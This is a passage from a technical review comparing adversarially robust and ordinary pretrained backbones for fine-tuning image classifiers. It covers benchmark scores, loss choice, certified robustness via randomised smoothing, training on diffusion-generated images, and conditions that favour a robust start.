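| Full, 5 epochs | ConvNeXt-T, TRADES | 1 | 6.07 | DeiT-S, standard loss | 5 | 3.91 |
| Head only, 50 epochs | DeiT-S, standard loss | 1 | 9.13 | EfficientNet-B0, standard loss | 9 | 0.98 |

Robust backbones take the top three places under both kinds of limited training, five-epoch training and linear probing. But when ranked by sum score, they come first, third and fifth after five epochs, and first, fifth and tenth in linear probing, with large ordinary backbones in between. Some of those ordinary backbones probably rank this high because of their performance on clean and corrupted images.

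All of these limited runs gave poor classifiers. The best sum score was 7.73 after five epochs and 9.13 for linear probing, or average accuracies of 26% and 30%. The best 50-epoch run averaged 66%. The two limited-run scores are 61% and 53% lower than the best 50-epoch score, though the paper mistakenly describes the 50-epoch score as 61% and 53% higher. Training for 50 epochs is therefore the better choice when compute allows, whichever backbone is available.

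### Backbones trained on the same images

The winning ConvNeXt-B was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000 classes, while all five robust backbones were pretrained only on the usual 1,000. That difference seems to explain the winner's lead. After 50 epochs of TRADES training, the robust ConvNeXt-B scored 16.63 and an ordinary one pretrained on the same 1,000 classes scored 16.42, so adversarial pretraining made almost no difference. Pretraining the ordinary backbone on ImageNet-22k instead added 3.37 points.

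Clean pre-training on a larger dataset did not help every architecture, though. With the same loss and 50 epochs in both cases, the ordinary ViT-B scored 12.50 after pre-training on the smaller ImageNet and 9.20 after pre-training on the larger one.

Five architectures appear in both robust and ordinary versions pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet. The table gives their sum scores, averaged over the two losses, with the robust version before the slash.

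| Architecture | Size | Full, 50 epochs | Full, 5 epochs | Head only, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Medium | 10.81 / 8.38 | 5.47 / 2.41 | 5.58 / 3.27 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Medium | 12.67 / 14.90 | 6.90 / 3.24 | 7.01 / 3.22 |
| DeiT-S | Medium | 12.19 / 7.63 | 2.52 / 4.65 | 8.05 / 2.34 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Large | 15.20 / 15.41 | 2.15 / 4.82 | 3.10 / 4.23 |
| ViT-B | Large | 8.51 / 11.90 | 2.14 / 3.45 | 1.59 / 3.65 |

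Among the medium-sized models, the robust start more than doubled the average score in linear probing, from 2.94 to 6.88, and helped all three architectures. The advantage was smaller after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, which lets the whole network change. There, the robust start raised the average from 10.30 to 11.89 but made ConvNeXt-T worse.

Among the large models, the robust version surprisingly has the lower sum score in every cell. Limited tuning is a likely cause. The researchers allowed 140 minutes of hyperparameter search for each combination, whatever its size, so large models got fewer trials. It is hard to explain otherwise why a linear probe on the robust ConvNeXt-B scores less than half as much as one on the smaller ConvNeXt-T. Hua and colleagues got good results from linear probes on a robust Swin-B, which is just as large.

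The choice of score also matters here. In linear probing with TRADES, the robust ConvNeXt-B has a higher Borda score than its ordinary counterpart (1,484 against 715) but a lower sum score. It must have done better in most of the comparisons under attack and worse on clean images.

The researchers point out that robust backbones gained less from scale. Their average score rose by 12% from medium to large, compared with 43% for ordinary supervised backbones. The researchers think the medium-sized robust models had less room for improvement. That is possible, but the robust ViT-B did worse than the robust DeiT-S in all three protocols, which looks more like a training problem than a limit on how much the models could improve.

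These results are also less favourable to robust backbones than those in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, where the robust backbone beat its ordinary counterpart in all nine comparisons at each budget. That paper compared only accuracy under attack, while the benchmark's scores also include any gains an ordinary backbone makes on clean and corrupted images.

### Changing the loss after pretraining

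A developer with a robust backbone must also choose a loss for fine-tuning. All five robust backbones were pre-trained with the standard adversarial loss, so changing the loss meant switching to TRADES. After 50 epochs, the best configuration with a robust backbone used TRADES on five of the six datasets.

The benchmark reports a p-value of 0.041 for this, which would be correct if 40% of the entries had switched. But the researchers trained every robust backbone with both losses, so half of the entries switched and the p-value should be 0.11. The average ranks of the two groups didn't differ significantly either.

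Switching losses raised the sum score of four of the five robust backbones and lowered ResNet-50's by 2.0 points, for an average gain of 1.7 points. TRADES also raised the average of the five ordinary counterparts by 0.8 points, although they had no adversarial loss to switch from. About half of the gain may therefore come from TRADES itself, whose loss includes a term for clean images. Trying both losses is easy advice to follow, but there is no good evidence that the switch itself helps.

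### Does robustness transfer, or only accuracy?

The success of a large clean source fits an argument that Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2024) make in *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness*. They fine-tuned supervised and self-supervised pretrained networks on 12 target tasks with different amounts of data. They conclude that transfer learning makes a network more robust by raising its clean accuracy, and that the source network's robustness does not carry over.

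One way to test this is to split robust accuracy into two factors:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × r

Here r is the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under attack. If Vaishnavi and colleagues are correct, a robust start should raise clean accuracy and leave r about the same.

Hendrycks and colleagues' transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence against them than it first appears, because robust overfitting had weakened the baseline. Against that baseline, r rose from 0.52 to 0.66 while clean accuracy hardly moved, from 87.3% to 87.1%. When the best checkpoints are compared under AutoAttack, r rises only from about 0.61 to 0.63, and clean accuracy rises by 1.8 points. The higher clean accuracy accounts for roughly half of the improvement in robust accuracy.

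That comparison also lacks an ordinary pretrained start. The experiments below include one, and in each row only the starting weights or the training schedule differ. The attacks vary between rows, so values of r can only be compared within a row.

| Source of the figures | Target and training | Ordinary start: clean / robust (%) | r | Robust start: clean / robust (%) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
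| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, head only, clean | 83.05 / under 0.05 | 0.00 | 72.05 / 17.70 | 0.25 |
| Davchev and colleagues | CIFAR-10, last block, PGD | 60.8 / 1.0 | 0.02 | 81.3 / 39.1 | 0.48 |
| Davchev and colleagues | CIFAR-10, all layers, PGD | 81.5 / 39.2 | 0.48 | 82.6 / 41.3 | 0.50 |
| Liu and colleagues | Caltech256, all layers, PGD | 64.66 / 39.86 | 0.62 | 75.90 / 48.37 | 0.64 |
| Liu and colleagues | Stanford Dogs, all layers, PGD | 41.99 / 13.32 | 0.32 | 60.09 / 19.80 | 0.33 |
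| Ngnawé and colleagues | Aircraft, all layers, Auto-PGD | 73.8 / 32.0 | 0.43 | 74.0 / 56.5 | 0.76 |

In the clearest counterexample, the first row, the robust start lowered clean accuracy by 11 points and raised robust accuracy by almost 18, so better clean accuracy can't have caused the gain. Nern and colleagues' bound for linear heads explains how stable frozen features can produce such a gain.

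Chen, Hu and colleagues found in *CARTL* that the usual practice of freezing the early layers and fine-tuning the rest improved clean accuracy on the target task but weakened the network's inherited robustness.

When adversarial training updates every layer, most of the evidence favours Vaishnavi and colleagues. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy rose by 11 and 18 points while r barely changed. Salman and colleagues' results give a reason to expect this. Their robust ImageNet networks matched or beat ordinary ones at classifying, detecting and outlining objects in clean target images, perhaps simply because a robust start supplies better general features.

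The Aircraft result is the hardest to explain. The two starts gave almost the same clean accuracy, but robust accuracy was 24.5 points higher from the robust start. Some of this difference is due to the training schedule, because only the ordinary backbone trained with a gradually rising budget. The same schedule lowered a robust ConvNeXt's robust accuracy by 12.3 points on this dataset. If it had a similar effect on the Swin, about half of the difference would remain.

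A higher r doesn't prove that robustness transferred. When Davchev and colleagues trained a network against PGD, starting from ordinary pretrained weights instead of random ones raised r from 0.43 to 0.48, although a clean source has no adversarial robustness to transfer. Better features can evidently increase a network's margins as well as its clean accuracy.

Their conclusion therefore fairly describes long adversarial fine-tuning in most of these experiments, but it is wrong for frozen backbones. If a robust start helps mainly by improving clean accuracy, a backbone pretrained on a large clean dataset can serve instead, as the ConvNeXt from ImageNet-22k did. But if the backbone has to stay frozen, more clean data won't make its features stable under attack.

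### Certified robustness

Vaishnavi and colleagues extend their conclusion to certified robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a proof shows that no change up to a given size can cause a misclassification, whereas accuracy under attack shows only that particular attacks failed.

The dominant method is randomised smoothing. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability p on a noisy copy, no change of overall size ‖δ‖₂ smaller than

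R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and p must be above one half. In practice, p is a cautious estimate from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.

With σ = 0.25, a network that classifies 80% of the noisy copies correctly has a certified radius of 0.21, and one that classifies 95% correctly has a radius of 0.41. Pretraining that helps a network recognise noisy images therefore increases its certified robustness directly, even if the source training involved no attacks. For this kind of certificate, the claim that robustness comes from better accuracy on noisy images is almost true by definition. The claim is not very useful for predicting what happens to PGD-trained weights.

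Certified and ordinary robust accuracy are also hard to compare. Changing every value of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255, the usual limit for an attack, gives a total change of 1.74 in L2 norm, so a certified radius of 0.41 covers only a small part of what that limit allows.

Transfer is attractive here mainly because it saves computation. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati) proposes it because certified training takes a great deal of computation, scales poorly to larger networks and datasets, and has to start again whenever the developer adds data or changes the network. Developers reuse adversarially trained weights for much the same reasons.

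### Training on generated images

Researchers can also add extra images directly to the target training data. For CIFAR-10, they now usually generate these images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise step by step.

1. Train the generator on the target's own training images and labels.
2. Generate millions of new images for the target classes.
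3. Train a classifier adversarially from random weights on a mixture of real and generated images.

The generator gives the classifier far more variety, although it adds no photographs that the developer didn't already have. This variety limits robust overfitting because the network rarely trains on the same picture twice.

Such methods are usually compared on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests submitted networks with AutoAttack and offers many of them for download. Its maintainers also accept results from stronger attacks, so a network's score can fall after publication. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces older rows from the leaderboard, and the benchmark tracker CodeSOTA lists three higher scores. The table compares these scores with those from adversarial ImageNet pretraining, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

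| Training | Network | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial ImageNet pretraining, then fine-tuning (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 54.9 |
| 100 million generated images | ResNet-18 variant | 58.6 |
| 10 million generated images | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 60.3 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | Wide ResNet 70-16 | 66.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Wide ResNet 70-16 | 70.7 |
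| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Wide ResNet 70-16 | 71.1 |

CodeSOTA's list is incomplete, so the current record is at least 71.1%. The networks at the bottom of the table are far larger than the pretrained one. The ResNet-18 variant in the second row is a fairer comparison. It is smaller than the pretrained network but still beats it by 3.7 points, with about the same clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, generated images have improved robustness more than a robust start has, but they also take far more computation. Using each of 50 million images once involves as many training examples as 1,000 epochs on the original 50,000, and each example needs a multi-step attack. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs, though the ImageNet pretraining beforehand also took computation.

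The quality of generated images matters as much as their number. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews work that measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Better images made adversarial training more efficient, and poor ones limited the benefit of adding more. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with network and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too.

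This is a problem for small target datasets. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while Flowers102 has ten in the benchmark's training set. A generator trained on so few would mostly reproduce them. A developer could use a generator pretrained on web images, but that is also transfer learning, with knowledge from the source transferred through images instead of weights. The generated images might also differ from the target's in important ways, especially if the target consists of medical scans or other specialised images.

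In addition to generated images, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal features as a training signal for the classifier. This improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Tests on CIFAR-10 with between zero and 50 million generated images showed that adding images still mattered. On ImageNet, the method also helped when large self-supervised backbones were adversarially fine-tuned, with and without generated images. Pretrained weights and generated images can therefore work together.

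The diffusion model itself can also serve as the backbone. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains classifier heads on diffusion features without any adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, these classifiers had clean accuracies of 71% to 82% and were much more robust than an ordinary fine-tuned ViT-B, but less robust than the leading adversarially trained networks. The paper also compares them with Chen and colleagues' adversarially pretrained networks after clean fine-tuning, but this is a weak baseline because clean fine-tuning was the least effective way to use those weights.

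### Conditions that favour a robust start

Theory supports a robust start most clearly when target images are scarce. *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (2024) considers source and target tasks that share one set of features, with a linear head for each task. It bounds how far the robust error on the target can exceed the best possible, and the bounds imply that adversarial training on a diverse set of source tasks helps when the target has little data. The assumption of shared features fits a good frozen backbone but doesn't directly cover full fine-tuning, where training on the target can change the features.

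The experiments partly support the idea that a robust start helps most when data is scarce. With the two better methods in Xu and colleagues' tests, it helped far more on the small texture dataset DTD-57 than on CIFAR-100. But all six datasets in the benchmark were also small, and an ordinary backbone pretrained on a larger source dataset still performed better there. Scarce data is a reason to want better source features, but adversarial pretraining is only one way to get them.

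In the table, "strong" means several independent experiments show the same effect, and it is too large to be noise. "Moderate" means the evidence is consistent but comes from few datasets or has another plausible explanation, and "weak" means the results conflict.

| Condition | Favours a robust start | Favours an alternative | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target data | A few thousand images or fewer | Tens of thousands of images, enough to learn robust features or train a generator | Moderate. Theory and several experiments agree, but a large clean source won on six small datasets. |
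| Epochs | A handful of epochs | 50 epochs or more, where ordinary weights with a gradually rising budget can catch up in clean accuracy | Moderate. Few experiments vary the length of training alone. |
| Layers updated | The head alone, or the head and a small set of other weights | Every layer | Strong. Adversarial linear probes on ordinary backbones fail almost completely. |
| Task similarity | Target images on which the source features stay accurate and stable | Very different images, such as small pictures enlarged to the source's size | Moderate for frozen backbones, weak for full fine-tuning. |
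| Budget | A target budget no larger than the source budget | A larger target budget, unless the fine-tuning can change the features | Moderate. The clearest test used Stanford Dogs, whose images overlap with ImageNet. |
| Model size | Perhaps medium-sized models | Perhaps large models with a much larger clean source | Weak. The benchmark favours medium-sized models, but large robust backbones did well in other experiments. |
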